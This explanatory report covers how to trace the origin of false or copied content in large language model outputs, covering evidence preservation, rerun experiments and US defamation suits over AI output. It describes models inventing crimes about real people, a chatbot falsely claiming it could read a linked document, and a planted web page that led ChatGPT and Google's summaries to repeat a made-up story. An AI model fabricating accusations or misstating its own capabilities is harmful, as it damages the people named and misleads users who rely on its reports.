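# Who is responsible when an AI model's output comes from a user's document or from its training data

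## Where the content of a model's answer can come from

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to a request. People use products built on these models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to summarise documents, answer questions and draft letters. Some of the output is false, and some of it copies other people's work. When an output harms somebody, it is hard to identify who is responsible because, unlike most letters and newspaper articles, it was not written by a person. Its content may have come from a document the user supplied, a web page the system looked up, the texts a company used to train the model, or no source at all. In this report, the "origin" of a piece of content means which of these four cases applies.

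A consultant might upload a report on a supplier and ask an AI assistant for a summary. If the summary includes a false claim that a court convicted the supplier's director of fraud, and the supplier loses a contract as a result, the director will want to know who is to blame.

### How a model builds an answer

A model writes an answer in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it computes a probability for each possible next token, draws one, adds it to the answer and repeats the calculation. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, express the procedure in a formula, which in slightly simplified notation reads

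$$t_i \sim p_W(\,\cdot \mid C,\ t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1})$$

Here $t_i$ is the next token, $t_1$ to $t_{i-1}$ are the tokens of the answer so far, $C$ is the context and $W$ stands for the weights.

The weights are the numbers that a model learned in training, billions of them in a large model. During training, a company runs an enormous body of text through the model and adjusts the weights so that the model predicts that text better. Afterwards the model can no longer consult the text, so whatever it produces about the world without being given a document comes from the weights. Nobody can simply look up a fact in the weights, because each fact is spread over many numbers. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) points out that this also makes a fact hard to correct without expensive retraining. Sometimes the weights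 hold a training text so completely that the model can reproduce it closely, which engineers call memorisation.

The context is everything the model receives for one answer: the instructions, the conversation so far, any user document (a text or image that the user uploads or pastes in) and any retrieved document (a page or file that the system finds and adds). Answering with the help of retrieved documents is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Many assistants do this without being asked, so the consultant who uploaded one report may receive a summary based on the report and four web pages.

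Every token depends on both the weights and the context. Even copying a sentence word for word from the report requires the weights, since they determine that a request for a summary leads to sentences from the report rather than a poem. The context and the weights can also each supply part of the information needed for an answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes what happened inside Claude 3.5 Haiku when researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The question mentioned Dallas, and the weights supplied the facts that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. When the researchers replaced the model's internal representation of Texas with that of California, the answer changed to Sacramento.

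The summary of the supplier report can mix its sources in the same way. Suppose it contains the sentence "The director, who joined in 2019, has a conviction for fraud." The year may come from the report and the conviction from the model's weights. Anyone tracing the content therefore has to ask where each claim came from, rather than where the whole answer or sentence came from.

When the context and the weights disagree, a model's answer can follow either. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models a false statement, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked for the fact. The share of answers that followed the weights rather than the prompt ranged from 7% for company headquarters to 58% for countries' official languages, though the 7% is low partly because the smaller models had never learned the headquarters. Larger models relied more on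 their weights. Rewording the question changed a single model's result by tens of percentage points. In one mid-sized model, an irrelevant paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of answers that followed the false statement from 29% to 93%, but similar filler lowered it in some other models.

The models were fairly small and the prompts very artificial. A real report is more like the fluent, elaborated passages the researchers also tried, which made all 31 models more likely to follow the context. Still, nobody can infer where the fraud claim came from by applying a general rule that "the model follows its documents", because no such rule held across the models, or even across phrasings within one model.

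### Five origins for one accusation

The simplest possibility is that the report itself contains the accusation. Its writer made a mistake or lied, and the summary accurately repeats the false accusation.

The accusation may also come from a web page that the assistant retrieved, and such a page is easy to publish. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory—by hacking AI*, BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain recounts publishing an article on a personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first, citing an imaginary contest in South Dakota. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's search summaries were repeating the story as fact. A rival journalist tried to take the title with a similar article but failed, perhaps because other pages had by then repeated the first story. So someone who publishes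 a page can't be sure it will reach an answer. The consultant may never notice that the assistant ran a search.

The accusation may instead come from a training text, such as an old newspaper article that named the wrong person. If the newspaper later corrected the article, the correction does not change the weights the company trained on the original version. Neither the report nor any retrieved page will contain the claim, so the consultant has no source to open and check.

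The model can also wrongly combine two accurate sources. For example, the summary may attribute a fraud conviction to the director that belongs to someone else with the same surname. The Globe and Mail's *Fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has show cancelled over Google AI-generated misinformation* (2025) reports that Google's AI summary blended the Canadian musician's biography with that of another man with the same last name, and that a First Nation cancelled his concert after reading that he had been convicted of sexual assault and internet luring. The First Nation later apologised. MacIsaac sued Google for $1.5 million in February 2026 and dropped the suit in July, according to Powless's *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* (2026).

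When a model merges two statements, both may come from retrieved pages, both from the weights, or one from each. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, studied a closely related failure with the weights alone, switching web search off. They wrote biographies that fitted two similar scientists, added one fact that ruled out one of them, and asked which scientist the text described. The error rate over 2,925 questions ran from 2.5% to 37%, depending on the model and its settings. In many of the failures, the model gave the right answer when asked about the deciding fact by itself, so the information was in the weights but the model had attached it to the wrong person.

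Lastly, the model may have invented the accusation. In that case, nobody by that name has a conviction and no text mentions one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They explain that birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can get one right only if it learned that particular date in training, and seeing a date once is usually not enough. They prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, one should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training data contain no errors.

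The bound applies to a model straight after its first round of training, before the company has trained it further to admit ignorance. That further training helps unevenly. Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests of models give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", which rewards guessing. Anthropic found that Claude declined by default to answer questions about people, and that a signal for familiar names switched the refusal off. The signal could misfire on a name the model had seen but learned nothing else about, and the model then made something up. The director of a mid-sized supplier is an obvious candidate for this error, since the name may appear only in a company register and perhaps two trade articles. *PhantomBench*, a 2026 test built on things that do not exist, starts from the same finding, which it describes as well established, that models fabricate more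 about subjects that occur more rarely in their training data.

No source contains a merged or invented claim, so both kinds are fabrication in the broad sense. Some classifications separate them. *HAD* (2025), for example, lists confusion between individuals as an error of inference, apart from made-up content. The distinction is useful to an investigator because a merged claim involves a second person with a real conviction, and searching for the surname may identify that person.

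### Unfaithful to the document, or wrong about the world

The consultant asked for a summary of a report and cares whether it matches the report, while the director cares whether the accusation is true. Researchers call the consultant's problem a lack of faithfulness and the director's a factual error, and either can occur without the other.

If a report contains a false accusation and the summary repeats it, the summary is faithful to the report but wrong. An answer can also be correct but unfaithful to its source. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives the example of a document that says Google was founded in 2001 and an answer that gives the correct year, 1998. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) notes that a summary may also add a true fact that the document never mentions. A claim that the report doesn't support may therefore still be true. If the report correctly records an acquittal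 and the summary says the person was convicted, the summary is both unfaithful and wrong.

A model's skill at answering hard factual questions from its weights is a poor guide to its skill at keeping to a supplied document. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) scored the two separately. OpenAI's o3 scored 57% on the questions and 36% on the documents, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 31% and 70%. Newer models have replaced both, but a company that advertises a model as "accurate" should still tell its customers which task it means.

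### Supporting a sentence and causing it

Suppose the director's lawyer finds an old newspaper article that contains the accusation. The article supports the sentence in the summary, since anyone who believed the article would believe the sentence. But that doesn't show that the article played any part in producing the sentence, because the company may never have trained the model on it.

In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) call a source corroborative if it supports a statement and contributive if it caused the model to make that statement. They suggest that one might recognise memorisation by finding a training text that both matches the output exactly and strongly influenced it.

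A passage can cause a claim in a model's answer without supporting it. Suppose the report says that prosecutors investigated the director and dropped the case, but the summary says the director was convicted. Nothing in the report supports that claim, yet it would probably not have appeared without the passage on the investigation. A search for supporting text would find nothing and suggest that the model had invented the claim, while a search for causes would find the passage. Cohen-Wang and colleagues test whether a passage in the context is a cause by removing it and checking whether the probability of the generated sentence falls substantially.

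Removing the accusation from the report can also mislead. If the model's weights contain it too, the model may still produce it, even if the report contributed to the first answer. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Brink, Boer and Ulmer, 2026) examined questions that three small open models could answer from either a passage or their weights. A detector that reads the models' internal activity, and sometimes makes errors, attributed 87.1% of the answers to the passage. This suggests that the report is the more likely source when both contain the claim, but it doesn't settle the question in any particular case.

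Published figures on how much of an answer "comes from the context" can measure the context's support for the answer rather than its influence on it. *Lost-in-the-Later* (2025), for example, counts a statement as contextual if the context entails it and attributes everything else to the weights. It would attribute the garbled investigation to the weights, even though the report prompted it. The links that assistants attach to their answers are even weaker evidence. Germain notes that the linked page sometimes does not contain the information at all.

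### The parties, and why the origin might matter

The consultant is the user. The provider is the company that develops the model or offers it as a service, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. There is often a deployer between them, a business that uses a provider's model in its own product or work. In this case the deployer might be a software firm that sells a tool for vetting suppliers, or the consultancy itself. One company can be both provider and deployer, as Google is when it uses its own model in its search engine. The source's author is whoever wrote the report, web page or training text, and has usually had no dealings with the others. The injured person is the director, though in a copyright case it would be the owner of the copied text.

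The law often ties responsibility to what a person controlled, what they knew and what they could have done to prevent the harm, and the origin of the content affects all three. The consultant chose the report and could have read it, while the provider had probably never seen it. When the content comes from a retrieved page, the provider or deployer runs the search and can block a site after a complaint, while the user may not know the page exists. Only the provider had any say over the training texts, but it chose billions of them, and removing one claim from the weights is much harder than blocking a page. If the model invented the accusation, there is no author to share the blame with the provider that built the model, the deployer that put it into use and the user who passed on the summary without checking it.

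## Securing the record and rerunning the request

Evidence of where the fraud claim came from can disappear within days. The consultant may delete the chat, a website's owner may edit the page, and the provider may replace the model. Saving the record therefore comes before any experiment.

The consultant should first take screenshots of the original chat that show the date, the time, the links and any warnings, without deleting the chat or adding questions to it. They should then save the exact file they uploaded and a copy of every web page the answer links to. Next, they or the director's lawyer should write to the deployer and the provider, give the account and the time of the answer, and ask both to keep their records. Rerunning the request comes last. The director may have seen only the summary, and depends on the consultant for most of this.

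### What to keep and who holds it

| Item | Who usually holds it | How it gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt, with the earlier conversation | User's account, deployer, provider | The user deletes the chat, or an employer's policy removes it |
| Uploaded file, in the exact version | User, sometimes provider | Someone saves a newer version over it, or the provider's copy expires |
| Hidden instructions | Deployer, provider | The company rewrites them in a product update |
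| Retrieved passages, as they stood at the time | Deployer or provider, whichever runs the search | The website changes, or the search system refreshes its copy |
| Model version | Provider, deployer's logs | The provider upgrades or withdraws the model |
| Settings | User for visible ones, deployer for the rest | Someone changes them without noting the old values |
| Output, with its links | User's account, deployer, provider | The same ways as the prompt |
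| Warnings shown | User's screenshots, the company that designed the screen | The company redesigns the screen |

Hidden instructions are text that the deployer or provider places ahead of the user's request. In a tool for vetting suppliers, they might include a directive to list any criminal convictions of the directors, which could explain why a summary mentioned convictions. The settings include whether web search was on, whether the assistant could draw on earlier chats, and the temperature, a number that controls how random the choice of each token is.

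Each provider sets its own deletion periods. Under OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, an ordinary chat stays in the account until the user deletes it or a workplace policy removes it. OpenAI then schedules it for permanent erasure within 30 days, and support staff can't restore it during that time. OpenAI may keep a temporary chat, which stays out of the history unless the user saves it, for up to 30 days. A file in the user's ChatGPT library remains after the chat is deleted, but in company accounts some files outside the library can expire after 48 hours, even if the chat remains.

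A deployer's tool normally sends requests to the model through an API, an interface between programs. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API requests for up to 30 days to check for abuse. Approved customers can have their content left out of those logs under Zero Data Retention. If the consultant used a vetting tool on these terms, OpenAI may have nothing to hand over, and the software firm's own logs may be the only full record of the hidden instructions and the retrieved passages.

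The consultancy also has records to protect. Susskind (2026), in *Discoverability of AI Data*, advises lawyers to ask clients who uses which AI tools, including notetakers and drafting assistants that run in the background, and where those tools store their data. She also recommends naming chat histories in litigation hold letters, which tell people to stop deleting material that may be relevant to a lawsuit.

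### Getting logs from the company

A user usually can't save the hidden instructions, or the retrieved passages in the form the model received them. If the company won't provide them, a court may order it to. In 2025 the encyclopaedia publisher Britannica and the dictionary publisher Merriam-Webster sued Perplexity, whose product answers questions from web pages it retrieves. Britannica (2025) alleges that, to produce these answers, Perplexity copies its articles without permission.

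According to Minerva26's *The AI Company Is the Evidence Now* (2026), Perplexity's user activity log records the question, how the system chose and ranked the pages, the instructions it sent to the model, and the answer. One day of the log takes up about 20 terabytes. The instructions probably include the retrieved passages, so a log entry would cover most of the checklist.

Perplexity voluntarily gave Britannica the data it had produced in an earlier lawsuit by Dow Jones and the New York Post, including two snapshots of its retrieval database. In May 2026 Britannica asked for ten more months of data. Perplexity proposed sharing the cost, and when the two sides couldn't agree, it argued that the request was too burdensome. Magistrate Judge Cave found the data relevant but the full request out of proportion to the case, so she ordered one more snapshot and six more months of logs.

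Perplexity had informally estimated the hosting cost at $12,000 to $14,000 a month, then raised the figure to hundreds of thousands in formal declarations without explaining why. The judge was sceptical and limited Britannica's contribution to the $6,000 a month it had already offered. A burden argument had also failed in the Dow Jones case, where a judge ordered seven additional months of logs (Moreno, 2026, *Dow Jones Wins Order For More Months Of Perplexity AI Logs*).

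For someone in the director's position, the log is more useful than the snapshot, because a page may have changed between the day Perplexity took the snapshot of its database and the day it gave the answer.

The New York Times and other publishers have had a longer dispute with OpenAI over ChatGPT's logs. They sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and in May 2024 requested conversations related to their articles. They later alleged that OpenAI had been deleting a significant portion of its consumer logs since 27 December 2023, the day the Times's lawsuit became public. The Southern District of New York's *In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig. 5.16.25 Order* (2025) records that allegation and Magistrate Judge Ona Wang's instruction, three days earlier, to set aside logs due for deletion. OpenAI contested the instruction. Its *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*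 reports that the company has since restored users' control over their chats.

The publishers proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations in May 2025, then sought 120 million, and settled for 20 million out of the tens of billions that OpenAI keeps. In October OpenAI offered to search those 20 million itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work, but the publishers wanted all 20 million.

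OpenAI (2025) objected on grounds of burden and privacy. It stores old conversations in compressed form, with only limited details such as the date searchable, and must decompress each one before anyone can search its text. It also argued that removing names and contact details would still leave private information, such as a user's finances or immigration status. It added that, by the publishers' own estimate, at most 0.006% of ChatGPT conversations had any particular connection with their claims.

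Wang's November 2025 order in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* required OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. District Judge Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that he considered the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and the existing confidentiality order enough to protect users. He also held that conversations containing none of the publishers' text could still matter to OpenAI's defence, and that no authority required the court to choose the least burdensome method.

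In March 2026 Wang ordered another 88 million logs, all from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected articles and books (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). In July the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI, which they accused of hiding and destroying evidence and of misrepresenting for two years how well it could search its logs and training data (O'Brien and Noveck, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026). If the publishers are right, OpenAI overstated the burden it described in 2025.

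Courts don't always grant such requests. In the same litigation, Wang refused to make the Times hand over records of its own AI use. Susskind notes that Wang considered the records irrelevant to the central issue, and that the Times would have had to review more than 80,000 entries, which the court estimated would cost more than $1 million.

A bulk sample would be little use to the director. The law firm Anderson Kill notes that the 20 million conversations run from December 2022 to November 2024 and leave out temporary, deleted and Enterprise chats. Removing names from the sample could also remove the name of the person accused in the model's output. The director needs one identified conversation, which is easiest to get from the consultant's account. If only the provider still has it, the exact date and time will help, because OpenAI can search its compressed logs by date but not by content.

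### Tests an outsider can run

Once the record is safe, the investigator can compare the answer with the report. They should look for the accusation itself and for anything the model might have garbled into it, such as a dropped investigation or the conviction of someone with the same name. They should also check footnotes and text inside images. If the accusation is in the report, the report is its most likely source, but the report could still be the source even if the investigator doesn't find the accusation there.

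The investigator then repeats the original request word for word in new chats, because an opponent will examine any new wording. OpenAI, for example, accuses the Times of manipulating prompts to force ChatGPT to reproduce articles. Temporary chats give a clean start, but OpenAI warns that a user can't reopen an unsaved one from the history after leaving it, so the investigator has to save every output.

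The next step is the rerun test, which repeats the request with one source removed or changed. Removing the whole report would leave the model nothing to summarise, so it is better to cut only the suspect passage, or to ask directly about the director both with and without the report attached.

Suppose the report has a paragraph on the director's legal history. The investigator turns off web search, runs the request 50 times with the full report and 50 times with that paragraph removed, and counts the summaries that call the director a convicted fraudster. In this hypothetical example, the claim appears in 46 of the 50 runs with the paragraph (92%) and 3 of the 50 without it (6%).

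Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large. With 50 runs in each group, the usual 95% margins put the true rates at roughly 81% to 97% with the paragraph and 2% to 16% without it. The counts also give a rough answer to the question the director cares about, which is whether the claim would have appeared anyway. If about 3 runs in 50 produce it without the paragraph, then at most about 3 of the 46 would have contained it regardless, and the paragraph made the difference in the other 43:

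$$\frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1} = \frac{0.92 - 0.06}{0.92} \approx 0.93$$

Here $p_1$ is the rate with the paragraph and $p_0$ is the rate without it. Using the least favourable end of both margins lowers the result to about 0.80. Both figures apply to the consultant's original answer only if the reruns used the same model, instructions and settings.

A garbled account of a dropped investigation could produce the same counts, so only reading the paragraph can establish whether it contains the accusation.

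With search off, the claim in the three runs without the paragraph must have come from the weights, from some other part of the context, or from invention. If the court and year are the same in all three, the model may have learned the claim from a training text. If the court is different each time, the model is probably inventing it, as in Kalai's birthday test.

### When a rerun misleads

Running each version once isn't enough. At the rates above, a single run of each would fail about one time in seven to show the claim appearing with the paragraph and not without it. Small samples can also make a rare claim look impossible. If the claim never appears in ten runs, its true rate could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. Fifty runs without the claim lower that limit to about 6%. The investigator should decide before counting whether "faced fraud allegations" counts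 as repeating the claim, and should keep the runs that don't help their case.

Cutting the suspect paragraph also shortens the report and moves the remaining text. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller found that even an irrelevant paragraph can greatly change which source a model follows. A sensible control is to cut an unrelated paragraph of similar length instead. If the claim still appears in about 46 of 50 runs, the content of the suspect paragraph mattered. If it appears in only 20, the model is also reacting to the edit itself.

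A claim that appears in two sources can defeat the test altogether. Suppose a web page repeats the accusation in the report, and the investigator tries all four combinations:

| Suspect paragraph in the report | Web search | Runs with the claim, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Present | On | 49 |
| Cut | On | 45 |
| Present | Off | 46 |
| Cut | Off | 3 |

The bottom row shows that either source is enough to produce the claim and that the claim mostly disappears when both are removed. Someone who tried only the first two combinations would see a drop from 49 to 45 and might conclude that the report had almost no effect. Someone who only switched off the search would say the same of the web page.

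"Search off" must mean that the model receives no web pages at all. OpenAI's API has a setting that stops live internet access but still lets the model search stored copies of pages, and one of those copies might contain the accusation.

The investigator can't switch off the weights in the same way. If the second source may be a training text, the better test is to change one detail in the report and see whether the answer changes with it. For example, the investigator could change the date of the conviction from 2016 to 2013. If 44 of 50 summaries then give 2013, the model is taking the date from the report. This is good evidence about the date, but it only shows which source the model follows when the two disagree, and they may have agreed in the original request. The detail should be minor, and the investigator should clearly mark the altered copy because it contains a deliberate falsehood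 about a real person.

The most serious problem is that a provider can replace a product's model without changing the product's name. OpenAI's API offers some models under dated names, such as gpt-5.5-2026-04-23, and a deployer that recorded the dated name can request that version for as long as OpenAI offers it. Someone using a chat app often can't choose the version, and rerunning the request through the API would leave out the app's hidden instructions.

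The investigator therefore has to rerun the unaltered request first. If the claim appears in only 1 of 50 runs with the full report, the investigator hasn't recreated the original conditions and will learn nothing about the original answer by cutting the paragraph. The publishers suing OpenAI had the same problem on a much larger scale. After OpenAI added its filter, they could no longer use new prompts to measure how often ChatGPT had reproduced their articles, so they needed the 88 million older logs.

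## Liability for false statements about people

Defamation law lets people sue over false statements that damage their reputation. In the United States, a plaintiff must generally prove four things: the defendant made a false factual claim that harms the plaintiff's reputation, the defendant published it to someone else, the defendant was at fault, and the plaintiff suffered damage (Bloomberg Government, *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies*). *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, counts nine defamation claims over AI output filed in US courts by June 2026.

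The supplier's director would have to prove the same four elements. The origin of the fraud accusation affects some of them much more than others.

### What the director would have to prove

A false accusation is false whether the model copied it from a document or invented it, but its origin can affect what the summary asserts. The sentence "According to the report, the director has a fraud conviction" accurately describes a report that contains the accusation. The attribution offers only limited protection, because US law generally treats someone who repeats an accusation as if they had made it themselves.

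Other outputs are false because they misdescribe their source. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accused Sergii Grybniak of fraud and of selling unregistered securities. A federal court ruled for the SEC on registration but not on fraud, and the parties settled without an admission. Google's AI and Grok, the chatbot on X, then allegedly told users that a federal court had found Grybniak responsible for fraud or deception, and Grybniak sued both companies. According to the Volokh Conspiracy, newspapers often face such claims. In such a case, the source document is the best evidence that the statement is false.

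Publication means communicating the statement to at least one person other than the plaintiff. A private chat with one user may be enough, though OpenAI argued in an early motion in the Walters case that ChatGPT's output isn't publication. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* notes that the court rejected the motion without explaining why. An answer that only the director saw would not count, so the director can't create a claim by rerunning the request privately.

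The level of fault a plaintiff must prove depends on whether they are a private person or a public figure. A private person usually has to prove negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. A public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. The director of a mid-sized supplier is probably a private person.

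The origin of a false statement matters most when deciding whether the provider acted reasonably. A newspaper that reprints a story from a reputable news agency can often show that it acted reasonably, and a provider might make the same argument about a claim its model learned from a reputable newspaper. If the model invented the claim, the provider has no source to cite and can only defend how it built, tested and supervised the model.

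The origin of the statement also affects proof of harm. If an old newspaper article made the same accusation, the provider can argue that the client read it there and would have cancelled the contract anyway. The provider can't easily argue this if the accusation appears nowhere else. Some states presume harm from certain statements, including accusations of crime, under a rule called defamation per se.

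### Walters v. OpenAI

In this case, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarize the same document twice, once with the document's text and once without it. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) describes the two chats step by step. It is one side's brief, but it relies on the chat logs and sworn testimony.

On 3 May 2023 the Second Amendment Foundation (SAF), a gun-rights group, sued the attorney general of Washington State over an investigation into the group. Frederick Riehl, a journalist who sat on its board, had a press release about the lawsuit and a copy of the complaint, the document that begins a case. He pasted sections of the complaint into ChatGPT and asked for a summary of the allegations, which ChatGPT gave accurately.

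Riehl then opened a new chat and gave ChatGPT a link to the complaint, asking for a list of the accusations "against the defendant". The version Riehl used, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had no internet access, and it first replied that it couldn't read or retrieve documents. Riehl entered the link again, and the next reply, presented as based on a review of the document, described a lawsuit about embezzlement by an unnamed treasurer of the foundation. When Riehl asked again whether ChatGPT could read the link, it answered yes and named Mark Walters as the defendant. Riehl then asked for the paragraph about Walters, and ChatGPT generated one.

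Walters was a nationally syndicated radio host and a friend of Riehl's. He had never been the foundation's treasurer and had no part in the lawsuit. Riehl found that the case number in the output belonged to an unrelated case, then phoned the head of the foundation, who confirmed that the accusation was made up.

The second chat gave the model very little information. The web address contained the foundation's initials and the word "Complaint", and the request assumed a defendant who faced accusations. These cues may have shaped the answer, but they didn't support it. The next day Riehl and Walters both re-entered the original prompts word for word, and neither got the accusation again. That suggests the model invented the accusation rather than reproducing memorised text, although two failed attempts can't rule out a memorised claim that the model produces only occasionally.

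Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment on 19 May 2025. Summary judgment ends a case without a trial when the undisputed facts favour one side. *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C*, a summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, lists three independent grounds for the ruling.

First, Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as a statement of "actual facts" about Walters. ChatGPT had displayed warnings to Riehl that it couldn't open the link and that its knowledge cutoff came before the lawsuit. OpenAI had also warned in its terms and other notices that answers could be inaccurate. Riehl had the real complaint, and he admitted knowing within an hour and a half that the summary was false.

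That reasoning depends heavily on the reader's situation. The consultant uploaded the supplier report to avoid reading all of it, and the assistant could open the file, so it gave no warning that it couldn't. A general notice about mistakes would be all this case had in common with Riehl's.

The second ground was fault. Walters offered no evidence of what a careful company in OpenAI's position would have done. OpenAI's expert, Christopher Jules White, wrote that the company had gone to great lengths to reduce fabrication, including by training its models with human feedback. He added that nobody can predict every error and that a provider can't feasibly check each answer for accuracy as the model writes it. Walters didn't rebut this evidence, and Cason relied on White's description of OpenAI's efforts as "industry-leading".

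Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, because it knew ChatGPT would sometimes make things up. In passages quoted in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, Cason answered that this would make OpenAI liable for any mistake, however much care it had taken, and that negligence requires more than a mistake.

Cason also found that Walters was a public figure on gun rights, so Walters needed clear and convincing evidence of actual malice. Walters argued that the warnings supplied that evidence. According to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*, he found it hard to imagine a defendant showing "more awareness that it was circulating false information". The argument failed. Knowing that a model makes mistakes is different from knowing that a particular statement about Walters is false, and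 OpenAI stressed that nobody at the company knew of the output before Riehl saw it.

The third ground was damages. Walters conceded that the output had not harmed him, which also defeated any presumption that being accused of a crime had harmed him. He could not recover punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction, which Georgia law requires first.

According to Eric Goldman's blog, the case is too weak to settle much. The blog notes that if general disclaimers are enough to defeat liability, lawsuits of this kind have no future. It also questions measuring OpenAI against industry practice, since a company of its size largely sets that practice.

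### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker and conservative activist, sued Google over 22 outputs that its AI products allegedly gave between 14 August and 17 October 2025. They included accusations of rape and sexual assault, four separate claims that Starbuck took part in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, and a story about shooting a man in the leg. Starbuck alleges that the AI invented the claims and the sources it gave for them. Google didn't contend that any of the outputs were true.

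Google asked the Delaware Superior Court to dismiss *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* before either side had to produce evidence, and the court refused in July 2026 (Adams, 2026). At that stage, a Delaware judge accepts the plaintiff's factual allegations and decides only whether the claim could possibly succeed, so the ruling is little indication of who will win.

Unlike Walters, Starbuck had complained repeatedly. In December 2023 Starbuck posted publicly about false statements by Bard, a Google chatbot that the company later merged into Gemini, and a Google employee contacted Starbuck the same day. Starbuck posted again in February 2024, and two days later the employee wrote that her attempts to help had failed and that she had resigned. Starbuck later sent letters that reached Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 outputs.

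Google replied that the complaint didn't describe the letters' contents. Adams found it possible that the letters identified the same falsehoods and reached the people responsible for the AI's output, and that those people did nothing. If Starbuck can prove this, it would be evidence of actual malice. He has to prove the state of mind of particular people at Google, because the company as a whole has none for this purpose. Adams would not assume that the legal department fell outside that group.

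Google also relied on its disclaimers and on the Walters judgment. Adams pointed out that Cason had ruled after discovery, the exchange of evidence, when the court knew which warnings Riehl had seen. In Starbuck's case, nobody had yet established what Google's warnings said, how prominent they were, or whether people asking about Starbuck saw them. Google had also argued that, under Walters, a reader must have believed the statement, but Delaware law does not require this.

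Two of Starbuck's allegations came from the chatbot, which allegedly stated that it had given false information about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users and that it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives disliked. Google objected that Starbuck was relying on the AI's statements while calling it a habitual source of falsehoods. Brittain (2025) reports in *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit* that Google also accused Starbuck of deliberately misusing its tools to produce the outputs. Adams accepted the "admissions" as allegations because, without evidence about what the AI could do, they might be true, but did not find that a chatbot can report accurately on its own design.

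The most basic question, whether an AI output can be defamatory, remains open. Google assumed for this motion only that it can, and Adams expressly took no position. Google's three arguments also left out Section 230, the US statute that protects online services from liability for content that other people provide.

### Complaints and disclaimers as evidence of fault

A company that keeps producing a false statement after a complaint is in a worse legal position than one that never heard about it. Before the Delaware ruling, The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) suggested that Starbuck's allegation that publication continued after notice might be enough for actual malice. Reason's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* argues more generally that a company could be liable, even under the public-figure standard, if it learns that its software regularly produces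 a specific falsehood and doesn't take prompt and reasonable steps to stop it.

The "regularly" and "specific" requirements are harder to satisfy if the model is inventing claims. Suppose the director complains that an assistant keeps repeating a false conviction from a web page. The provider then knows which claim to look for and which page to block. But if the assistant invents a claim about fraud one week and a shooting the next, a complaint about the first gives little warning of the second. The outputs about Starbuck ranged widely, although the claim about the Capitol riot kept recurring. Google argued that Starbuck should have explained how Google could have fixed the problem. Adams knew of no binding authority that required this in a legal complaint, but a jury may well want that explanation.

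James Keene's case against Google in Illinois raises the same issues. Keene is a former FBI operative whose efforts to win the confidence of a suspected serial killer in prison became the television series *Black Bird*. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports Keene's allegation that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, claimed he was serving a life sentence and attributed this to Wikipedia. Keene alleges that the Wikipedia article contained no such statement. The AI may have combined details about Keene and the suspect.

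Google argued in a January 2026 brief, described in Mealey's *Google* (2026), that its disclaimers would keep ordinary users from taking AI Overviews as fact. In September Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the case proceed, finding that the parties disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared. Keene's amended complaint of 14 October alleges that false statements continued until late September 2026, about sixteen months after the first complaint to Google and despite a private apology from the company. Keene, like Starbuck, has to prove actual malice.

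A disclaimer therefore protects a company much less if the company can't show who saw it. The consultant's screenshots of the original chat may settle the point in either side's favor, and if they show an answer with no visible warning, the provider would lose one of its best arguments.

### A private business with lost contracts

Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, is closer to the director's position than a radio host or an activist is. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*, its sales staff noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024, and former customers told them they had read in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The government had never sued the company. Wolf River sued Google in March 2025.

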